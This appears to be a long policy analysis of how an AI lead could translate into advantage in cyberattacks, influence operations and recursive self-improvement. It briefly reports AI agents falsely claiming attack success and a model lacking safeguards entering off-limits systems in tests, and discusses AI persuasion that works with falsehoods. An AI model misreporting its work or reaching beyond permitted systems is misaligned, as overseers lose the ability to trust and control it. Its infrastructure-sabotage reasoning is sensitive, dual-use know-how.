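Stealing files from a company is much easier than shutting down a country's power stations on the day a war begins. To sabotage a power station, attackers have to understand its particular equipment, and a shortage of experts has limited how many such attacks a government can prepare. AI could remove that limit. With 10,000 agents, an attacker could assign ten to study each of 1,000 targets full-time. This is the best reason to think that powerful AI could carry out cyberattacks that were not possible before.

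There is some evidence that AI can attack industrial systems. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial system because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. The later checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts. But that simulation also lacked active defenders, and a real power station may have equipment that the attacker has never seen.

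Some of the most important systems are not connected to the internet. AI agents cannot reach them directly, even with many copies, and would need someone to carry in an infected device or a supplier to deliver altered equipment. Isolation is rarely perfect, because engineers have to install updates and copy data, so agents could look for the laptops and suppliers involved. That would take time and often human help. The simulated attacks avoided most of this difficulty because the models started with a connection to the network.

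To shut down many systems at a chosen moment, an attacker also needs secret access to them beforehand. The more systems it enters, the harder its access is to hide. If it had hidden access to 1,000 systems, and each intrusion had a one-in-1,000 chance of discovery on any given day, defenders would find about one a day. The chance that all 1,000 would stay hidden for a week is less than one in 1,000. A single discovery might also reveal the rest if the agents used the same methods everywhere.

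Today's tools make this problem worse. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that Google found automated attacks were fast but left traces that made them easier to spot. Google expects the tools to improve. An attacker could avoid waiting by breaking into every system within a few hours, but then it would have no time to learn how each one worked.

How much success an attacker needs depends on its aim. If it attacks 50 systems and has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each one, it should expect to disable 45. That could cause chaos in a country's ports or banks. But the chance of disabling all 50 is only about half of one per cent, assuming that the attacks succeed or fail independently. An attacker that feared retaliation with the systems that survived, above all nuclear forces, would find those odds very poor.

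The attacker could not know these odds in advance, either. It could test an attack on a copy of its rival's equipment, but not on the whole electricity grid with its real operators and undocumented repairs. During the attack, its commanders would rely partly on reports from agents, which might falsely claim success, as Claude did in the espionage campaign. Agents might also attack the wrong systems. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards tried to get into off-limits systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. A better model could reduce this danger, but a simulated test cannot rule it out.

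The victim would start repairs at once. Staff can disconnect infected machines, restore backups and run some equipment by hand. AI could help them if they still had power and working computers. Repairs could take months if the attackers had destroyed large machines instead of data. The attackers could also break in again after each repair if the original flaw remained. An outage of a few hours might still decide a battle if troops were ready to move during it. Without troops ready, the attacker would have angered its rival and shown it which flaws to fix.

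Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security experts and treat much of this as unsettled. Their open questions include how far AI will lower the cost of creating and carrying out cyberattacks, and whether it will change the balance between offence and defence enough to affect deterrence.

### Can the leader patch its own systems first?

AI that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender. The defender has some advantages, since it can give the AI its own source code, check new software before releasing it and change its network at will. But the attacker needs only one way in, while the defender has to close them all. Whoever has the best model first can use it to attack or defend.

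American companies have tried to give defenders a head start. OpenAI first limited Astra's advanced cyber skills to a small group of testers, then planned to extend access to more people who protect computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before the same skills become available without safeguards.

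Those who think a cyber lead could be decisive add that the leader could use its AI to find and fix the flaws in its own systems, then attack a rival that had not yet fixed the same flaws. For a few months, the leader could strike without much fear of a cyberattack in return.

But the two countries use much of the same software, so a fix released for American users can protect Chinese users too. After Astra found two unknown flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, OpenAI began reporting them to the people who maintain it, and the fixes will also make Chinese offices that use the software safer. To use such flaws as weapons, the American government would have to keep them secret, which would leave American companies exposed to anyone else who found them. It could secretly fix its own military systems, but it could hardly do the same for every bank and hospital. The plan works better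 where China uses software that Americans do not, because the United States can keep those flaws secret without endangering itself.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can use it to work out the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed it. After the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, though most did not work. Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers used in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Some of the increase could come from better detection, but organisations have little time to update their systems.

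Old infrastructure is the hardest to protect. A water company may use a control system that its manufacturer no longer supports, or may have to shut down a pumping station to install an update. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they could not scan, patch or monitor them properly.

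Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, acknowledged that none of this advice was new and thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. If so, many organisations have ignored the advice for years, and a leader could not count on fixing all their networks in a few months. Disconnecting a system can also make it less useful, since engineers may then have to travel to it rather than control it remotely.

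Old systems would also limit the leader's freedom to attack, because a rival can break into them without the best AI. Kimi K3 rarely took over the simulated company network, but a country can make thousands of attempts. China could therefore retaliate against badly protected American water companies even if its models could not break into the Pentagon's networks.

### What a few months are worth

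The British institute measured an American lead of four to seven months. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, that lead would let American models handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as Chinese models can. That advantage would help in almost any attack, but it does not seem decisive.

But averages can hide sudden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while its successor did so in every completed run. If a rival's military networks were about as hard to enter, a lead of one model generation could turn no access into almost certain access. The leader would not know whether its lead was enough until it tried, because it has no exact copy of those networks to practise on. The follower would not know either, so it might overestimate the danger.

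The lead also has to cover the time the leader needs to prepare. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and needs four months to fix its most important systems and five to get into its rival's. If it does both at once, it has two months left to attack before the rival has an equally good model. If it first spends three months deciding whether to attack, it has no time left. Each month also gives the rival time to disconnect its own important systems and search them with its own, weaker AI.

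A lead of a few months is more useful for spying. Spies need to get into only some of their targets, can do so at different times, and can try again when they fail. They might steal weapon designs or the rival's best AI model, and the stolen information would remain useful after the rival fixed the flaw that let the spies in. The follower can spy too, and stealing the leader's best model could end the lead in models.

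## Information operations and influence over what people believe

A country can also attack a rival by changing what people there believe, without breaking into any computers. An information operation is an organised attempt to do this by spreading, distorting or withholding information, often while hiding who is behind it. Governments ran such operations long before AI, using leaflets, radio stations and planted newspaper stories.

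Powerful AI could influence what people believe by persuading them in one-to-one conversations, filling public debate with fake people and fake news outlets, or shaping the answers chatbots give to questions about the world. Control over those answers comes closest to what Stokes, in his report for CNAS, calls "consolidated influence over the global information environment".

### Persuasion in conversation

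AI can already persuade people better than expert humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

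| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two more four-hour sessions, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
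| AI | Instructions to use information | About 13 |

Of the people who had opposed the proposal and then talked to the AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting it. The groups of human persuaders converted between 24 and 34 per cent.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words at a time almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. If that holds outside the experiment, a government could persuade people with falsehoods about as well as with facts.

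In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI has less effect on opinions about famous politicians. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points towards Donald Trump on a 100-point scale. Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro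 Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the same team found shifts of more than ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure. Voters probably had weaker opinions about the measure than about Trump.

It is less clear that tailoring arguments to each person makes AI much more persuasive. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that personalised persuasion could be a "dramatic force multiplier" and might change mass opinion quickly. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single written message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel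 et al., 2025) found that written messages changed attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax even without conversation, in three experiments with 4,829 people.

These effects fade over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift remained after a month, and in the presidential experiment about a third did. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign in the last week before a vote could therefore benefit from most of the effect, but a campaign to change a society over years would have to keep repeating its messages. Researchers do not yet know whether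 the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

A change of opinion also doesn't guarantee action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most action. A government that wanted foreign citizens to strike or refuse to fight would need to do more than change their opinions.

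### Fake people and fake newspapers

All these researchers paid people to take part, whereas a real campaign has to find an audience. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours, which is more than 1,000 full-time canvassers could spend talking in a month. AI can hold that many conversations, but it cannot make a million people willing to talk. If one person in 100 took part, and the effect were as large as in the experiments, average opinion across the country would shift by about 0.13 points out of 100. Months later, about 0.02 points of that shift would remain.

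Most operations therefore try to reach people through social media, and the recorded results are often poor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was editing reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The operations seem to have involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers. Their methods included forging documents and impersonating American officials.

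In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without it. It reached almost nobody. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI may have missed some posts, because by the user's count the platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days.

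How many people see a post depends heavily on which account posts it. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

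Anthropic found a similar gap between output and reach. An Istanbul company sold a platform that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and used voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic saw no evidence that the platform's posts had reached real communities. In Bangladesh, one person used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, with little work once the system was running. Anthropic found no sign that these had spread beyond the channels that first published them.

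Influence operations do better when they can publish through an established outlet. People working for Russian state media used Claude to write and edit material that Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT published or broadcast. AI made the work cheaper, and the outlets already had an audience. Another pro-Russian operation placed articles on mainstream African news sites, although several of its own Facebook pages had almost no followers.

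The two companies mainly see how people use the companies' own models. They could easily miss a government that ran its own AI, as the Chinese operators did, and would be just as likely to miss an American agency that did the same. Their cases may also overrepresent clumsy operations, since the best ones are hardest to find. View counts are a poor measure of harassment, because a threat can intimidate a dissident even if no one else sees it.

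### Who controls the answers

Popular chatbots already have a large audience. Pruet and colleagues estimate that about one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, and many people ask them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such conversations shifted political views even though nobody had told the chatbot to persuade. They warn that even if every campaign had equally good AI, the suppliers could influence the result by deciding which positions their models would argue for.

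AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a broader fear that the first country to master AI might spread its political model, much as Britain's industrial lead helped to spread its language, law and institutions. China's model includes algorithmic control of information. But Britain also ruled an empire for generations, whereas a country that merely buys a foreign chatbot can stop using it, at least until its schools and offices depend on it.

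The two countries' models can be slanted for different reasons. Chinese companies must respect their government's political red lines, and The Wire China notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan raised concerns about the resulting self-censorship. A student who asks a Chinese model about Taiwan may get Beijing's position or no answer at all. American models can be slanted without any order from Washington. Vargiu and Nai, in a comment quoted by Nature Asia, point out that gaps in what models know can make them spread more falsehoods for one side, even when told to be truthful. A model trained mostly on English text might also present American assumptions as neutral facts.

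The Chinese government has more experience than the US government in telling companies what they may publish. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could control who used an American model, but secretly changing the model's answers would be harder, because employees could leak an order to do so and competitors would gain customers by exposing it.

China gives up some control over what its companies' models say when the companies publish the weights. A Brazilian company that builds a school tutor on a Chinese model can train it to answer questions about Taiwan differently, but it might never think to check the model's answers. Researchers can find crude censorship by asking several models the same question, but they would struggle to find a slight bias in which facts a model leaves out.

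An AI supplier whose bias became obvious would lose some of its influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. A government would have to keep any slant small enough to escape notice. Nobody knows how much years of slightly slanted answers would change a country's opinions.

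### How much a lead would help

An eight-month lead probably adds little persuasive power. Hackenburg's experiments included ChatGPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and CAISI has found a Chinese model about as capable overall as the newer GPT-5. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many facts quickly, a better model may not help much, because people can read only so fast. Experiments with today's models cannot rule out that a far more capable AI could find arguments no current model can.

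Neither country can easily deny the other these tools. The campaign against Takaichi went ahead even though ChatGPT refused to help with it, and American campaigners could likewise download a Chinese model if American models refused. In an open debate, each side can also use AI to answer the other.

Governments can prepare their citizens too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning about AI's power to persuade in two studies with 3,208 people, and found that it made AI persuasion less effective. Labels seem less useful. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers have not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. People may need to know that someone is trying to change their minds, not just that an AI wrote the message.

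China blocks many foreign websites and chatbots, so an American lead in persuasive AI would be difficult to use on the Chinese public. Chinese operators, by contrast, can open accounts on American platforms. If Anthropic is right that powerful AI would allow repression on a far greater scale with fewer human enforcers, Beijing could also get better at finding and deleting foreign messages.

### A crisis over Taiwan

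An information operation could do much more harm when combined with other kinds of pressure. Suppose China wants to make Taiwan's government accept its terms without invading. It announces safety inspections of all ships bound for Taiwan. Insurers raise their prices, some shipping companies stay away, and people start to worry about fuel, almost all of which Taiwan imports. Being ahead in AI adds little at this point, because what China needs is ships and a coastline near Taiwan, and it already has both.

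On Tuesday night, payments fail at two large banks and a port loses its booking system. A lead in AI would matter most here, because better agents could get into better-protected networks, and many copies could work on different targets at once. An American lead would help Taiwan defend itself if its banks and ports had used American models to find flaws in their networks before the crisis.

On Wednesday morning, thousands of accounts claim that the banks are insolvent, the president has fled and American ships have turned back. Any recent model could write these posts, but hardly anyone follows the accounts, as with the posts about Takaichi. A hacker could reach far more people by taking over a television station's website or a minister's account and publishing the same claims there. A lead in hacking may therefore help an information operation more than any improvement in the writing.

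Each event also makes the others more believable. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank can pay out 10 per cent of its deposits in a day. An outage alone might lead customers to withdraw 3 per cent, and a rumour of insolvency alone might lead them to withdraw 2 per cent. But customers who hear the rumour while their cards are failing have a reason to believe it, and might try to withdraw 15 per cent as soon as the system recovers. The bank would then run out of cash, even though it was sound before the outage.

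Officials would need time to check claims. If they could check 50 an hour and 1,000 arrived at once, checking them all would take 20 hours. Some claims would seem to come from respectable institutions. During the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, an Iranian network attributed false claims to CSIS, Brookings and RAND, according to Anthropic. Officials would also need working cables and phone networks to issue corrections. Stokes and Ryan Claffey of CNAS describe control over the physical means of transmitting information as a central part of the contest over Taiwan.

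China could do much of this while behind in AI, because the harm comes largely from the timing. But the timing is hard to get right, because China's hidden access to the banks and the port has to last until the same night, and the ship inspections give Taiwan reason to look for intruders. The confusion might last only a few days, since the banks can restore their systems and the president can appear in public. China could keep up the inspections for months, but by then they would amount to ordinary economic pressure.

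A false belief that lasts only a few days could still start a war that neither government wanted. Chinese commanders might believe a false report that American ships were approaching, or Washington might blame Beijing for an outage that criminals had caused. A publication from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that AI is making cyberattacks easier and increasing the scale of information manipulation at a time of deep mistrust between major powers. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that governments would use such manipulation to drive a population to war. Once the public was angry, leaders might find it hard to back down, even after learning that the report behind the anger was false.

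## Self-improving AI and the size of the gap

A lead of a few months in hacking or persuasion would matter far more if it could grow quickly. The main reason to think it could is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

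Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree with the word "unquestionably" because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and research may need chips, data or other inputs that intelligence alone cannot supply. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers the key issue to be the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

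### How better software makes more researchers

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research while the number of chips stayed the same, so that only software could improve. They define software as everything in an AI system except the hardware, including the system's design, training methods and data.

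Better software lets the same chips run more copies of a model, and each copy can do research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one already has the chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier model this way, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. The copies might be inefficient researchers at first. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts. But the copies would need less computing power to do the same work as the software improved.

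Eth and Davidson use a simplified example to show why progress might then speed up or slow down. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can now run two AIs, which together write two papers a month. The table compares a case where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with a case where it takes 1.5 times as many.

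| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if they triple | Months | Papers needed if they grow by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers triples each time, the work grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. If it grows by only half each time, the workforce grows faster, and the arithmetic leads to infinite progress after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits before then, but nobody knows how far above human ability those limits are.

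### When progress accelerates

Eth and Davidson express this condition with r, the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress with a fixed number of chips accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Each software doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Together, the five doublings improve software about 30-fold, which takes ten months if r is 0.7 and less than two and a half months if r is 3. Progress could therefore be very fast for a year even if each doubling took longer than the last.

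Estimates of r compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimates range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Its estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out a lot of progress, because they measure efficiency and mostly exclude new abilities. They therefore raised their own best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. But researchers were also getting more chips every year, which may have caused some of the past improvement in software. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed number of chips.

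That range includes 1, so it doesn't show whether progress would accelerate. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it, but several of their adjustments are judgements rather than measurements. The technology gap in Sytsma's RAND model reinforces itself for much the same reason, so his results also depend on whether progress would accelerate.

Knowing r exactly would not be enough to predict how much software would improve. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also includes the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the effort lost when many researchers work in parallel.

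### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model, and that takes chips. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same chips, most might spend their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek balanced staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. If companies bought much more computing power per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages, then computing power and staff could probably substitute for each other.

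Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, while 0 means research needs the two in fixed proportions. They got 2.58 from one model and −0.10 from another, using the same 27 observations. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

Suppose researchers and chips matter equally at first, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. Its research effort would grow about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between them were 2.58, and not at all if it were 0.

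The two models differ in how large an experiment has to be. The first counts all computing power equally, while the second assumes that researchers must test ideas on AI models almost as large as the best ones, so experiments need more computing power as AI models grow. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to learn a lot from small tests. They note that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from AI models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They also expect better software to reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This would not help in the second model, because better software raises the standard for a frontier experiment just as fast.

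The data are too poor to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. An automatically generated summary posted with it puts r below 1 once compute bottlenecks are included.

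Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that progress cannot head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. In the faster case in the table, the tenth doubling would take less than five days, so two-month training runs would be too slow to sustain that pace. Eth and Davidson reply that training runs could get shorter. For example, a company whose training became 30 times as efficient could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date, and growth of that kind would still widen a lead.

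### Sixteen times ahead and six months ahead

Self-improvement can make a gap in capability much larger without making it last longer. Suppose software becomes twice as good every six months in both countries, and the leader is six months ahead, so its software is twice as good as the follower's. The leader then automates its research and progresses four times as fast. Six months later, its software is 16 times as good as the follower's, but the follower has reached the level at which the leader automated, and does the same.

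| Months since the leader automated | Leader's software | Follower's software | Leader's advantage | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 | 5.7 times | 6 months |
| 6 | 32 | 2 | 16 times | 6 months |
| 12 | 512 | 32 | 16 times | 6 months |

After six months, the leader's software is 16 times as good as the follower's. At the old speed, the follower would have needed two years to reach that level. But the follower now progresses four times as fast too, so it needs only six months.

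The 16-fold advantage and the six-month lead are both correct measures of the gap. The 16-fold advantage matters if the two countries fight today, because the leader's hackers or weapon designers would have much better software. But if the leader is still preparing, it has only six months before the follower can do what the leader can do now.

In this example, both countries progress at a constant speed after automating. If progress slowed instead, the gap would shrink. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the leader would be about 13 times as advanced as the follower when the follower automated, but only about twice as advanced a year later. If r were 3, the leader might approach the limits of software in about three months, before the follower had automated. The follower could reach the same limits six months after the leader.

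The delay itself can grow only if some factor affects the two countries differently. The leader might have many more chips, or secret methods that keep its r above 1 while the follower's stays below. It might also use its temporary advantage to stop the follower, but then the result would depend on what the leader's government did with its AI as well as on how fast the AI improved.

### What companies reported in 2026

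In September 2026, 22 researchers warned governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less.

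They also warn that a small lead could become a decisive advantage for a company or a state, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They accept that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns could prevent this. The paper is important partly because people who build frontier models signed it, though those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did so in a personal capacity. But Eth and Davidson co-wrote it, so it does not independently support their estimates.

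The best evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes from the companies developing it. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to the paper's summary. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, a level of ability it calls a "research intern". In July it had reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though this growth is hard to interpret without knowing the starting share.

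These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast AI improves. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but a longer program is not necessarily a better one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has also become the bottleneck there. If AI did four-fifths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only five times as fast.

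Whether this bottleneck disappears depends on how AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between running more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips and making AI able to do tasks that only people could do before. More copies of an AI that could not judge code reliably would just give people more code to review.

Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People can even misjudge whether AI helps at all, so measured gains would be much better evidence than surveys.

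Anthropic thinks that AI is multiplying what people can do while people still choose the direction, according to The Decoder. Clark expects this to change soon. In May 2026 he gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

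### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to research is not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without more people or more computing power. It requires that

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1.

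Eth and Davidson's simpler condition assumes that AI already does all the research. The extra terms allow for research that people and AI still share. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

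Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave researchers no benefit and Opus 4.8 made them four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, compounded. At the required 15 per cent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. If it only doubled, which is the top of METR's survey range, each point raised it by about 4 per cent.

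The conclusion is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began using AI agents heavily, which would lower r. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, think the gain per point is increasing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

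Even a real acceleration might be brief. AI may improve some parts of the software but not others, and the unchanged parts would then limit the whole. Some improvements are also limited in size. If a program uses half of a chip's potential, even a perfect AI programmer can only double its speed. Such a spurt would widen a lead only temporarily, because the follower could later make the same improvements.

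The acceleration might also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to come first in tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as programming and mathematics. Flaws in software are often easy to check too, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails. Self-improvement could therefore widen the gap in cyberattack capability long before it had much effect on factories or people's opinions.

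### Which country the loop would favour

Once AI does the research, China's large supply of trained scientists would count for less, and America's roughly fivefold advantage in computing power would count for more.

If r is above 1, this could lengthen even the delay between the countries. Suppose both countries automate AI research on the same day, and the American effort follows the faster case in the table of research papers, reaching the limit in eight months. A Chinese effort with a fifth as many AIs would take 40 months if it progressed a fifth as fast. This exaggerates the American advantage, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. If five times as many researchers progressed only 2.2 times as fast, China would need about 18 months.

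More chips also help if r is below 1, because an advantage in chips can last even though a head start fades. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a country with five times its rival's computing power eventually has software five times as good if r is 0.5, and about 43 times as good if r is 0.7. This assumes that AI researchers can replace experiments and that neither country copies the other.

Some software improvements may only work on very large models, which would again help the country with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is proportional to the square of training compute once good ideas are plentiful. A country with five times the training compute would then have 25 times the capability, even if its rival knew the same methods.

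These calculations treat each country as one laboratory, but competing companies divide the chips in both countries, and many chips serve customers instead of doing research. If America used a tenth of its computing power for AI research and China used half, the two research efforts would have equal computing power. American companies also face local opposition to new data centres, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

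China can also use AI to get more out of its own chips. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a benchmark from a Shenzhen research institute that tests how well AI writes kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip, for Huawei's Ascend processors. Clark thinks it will help China "do its own form" of recursive self-improvement. Better kernels could be especially valuable to a country short of chips. But if current kernels already reach half of the hardware's potential, improving them could at most double performance, which would not make up for a fivefold shortage.

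### A lead that rivals cannot see

Self-improvement would make it harder to judge a lead from released models alone. Suppose the leader in the earlier example releases each model six months after finishing it. Six months after automating, its newest public model would match the follower's best one, so outsiders would see a tie even though the leader's internal software was 16 times as good.

Preventing distillation is one reason for the leader to keep its best model private. Automating AI research would add another, because chips that serve customers could instead run artificial researchers, whose work becomes more valuable as they improve. A company would still need revenue, but it could sell an older model and keep the newest one for research.

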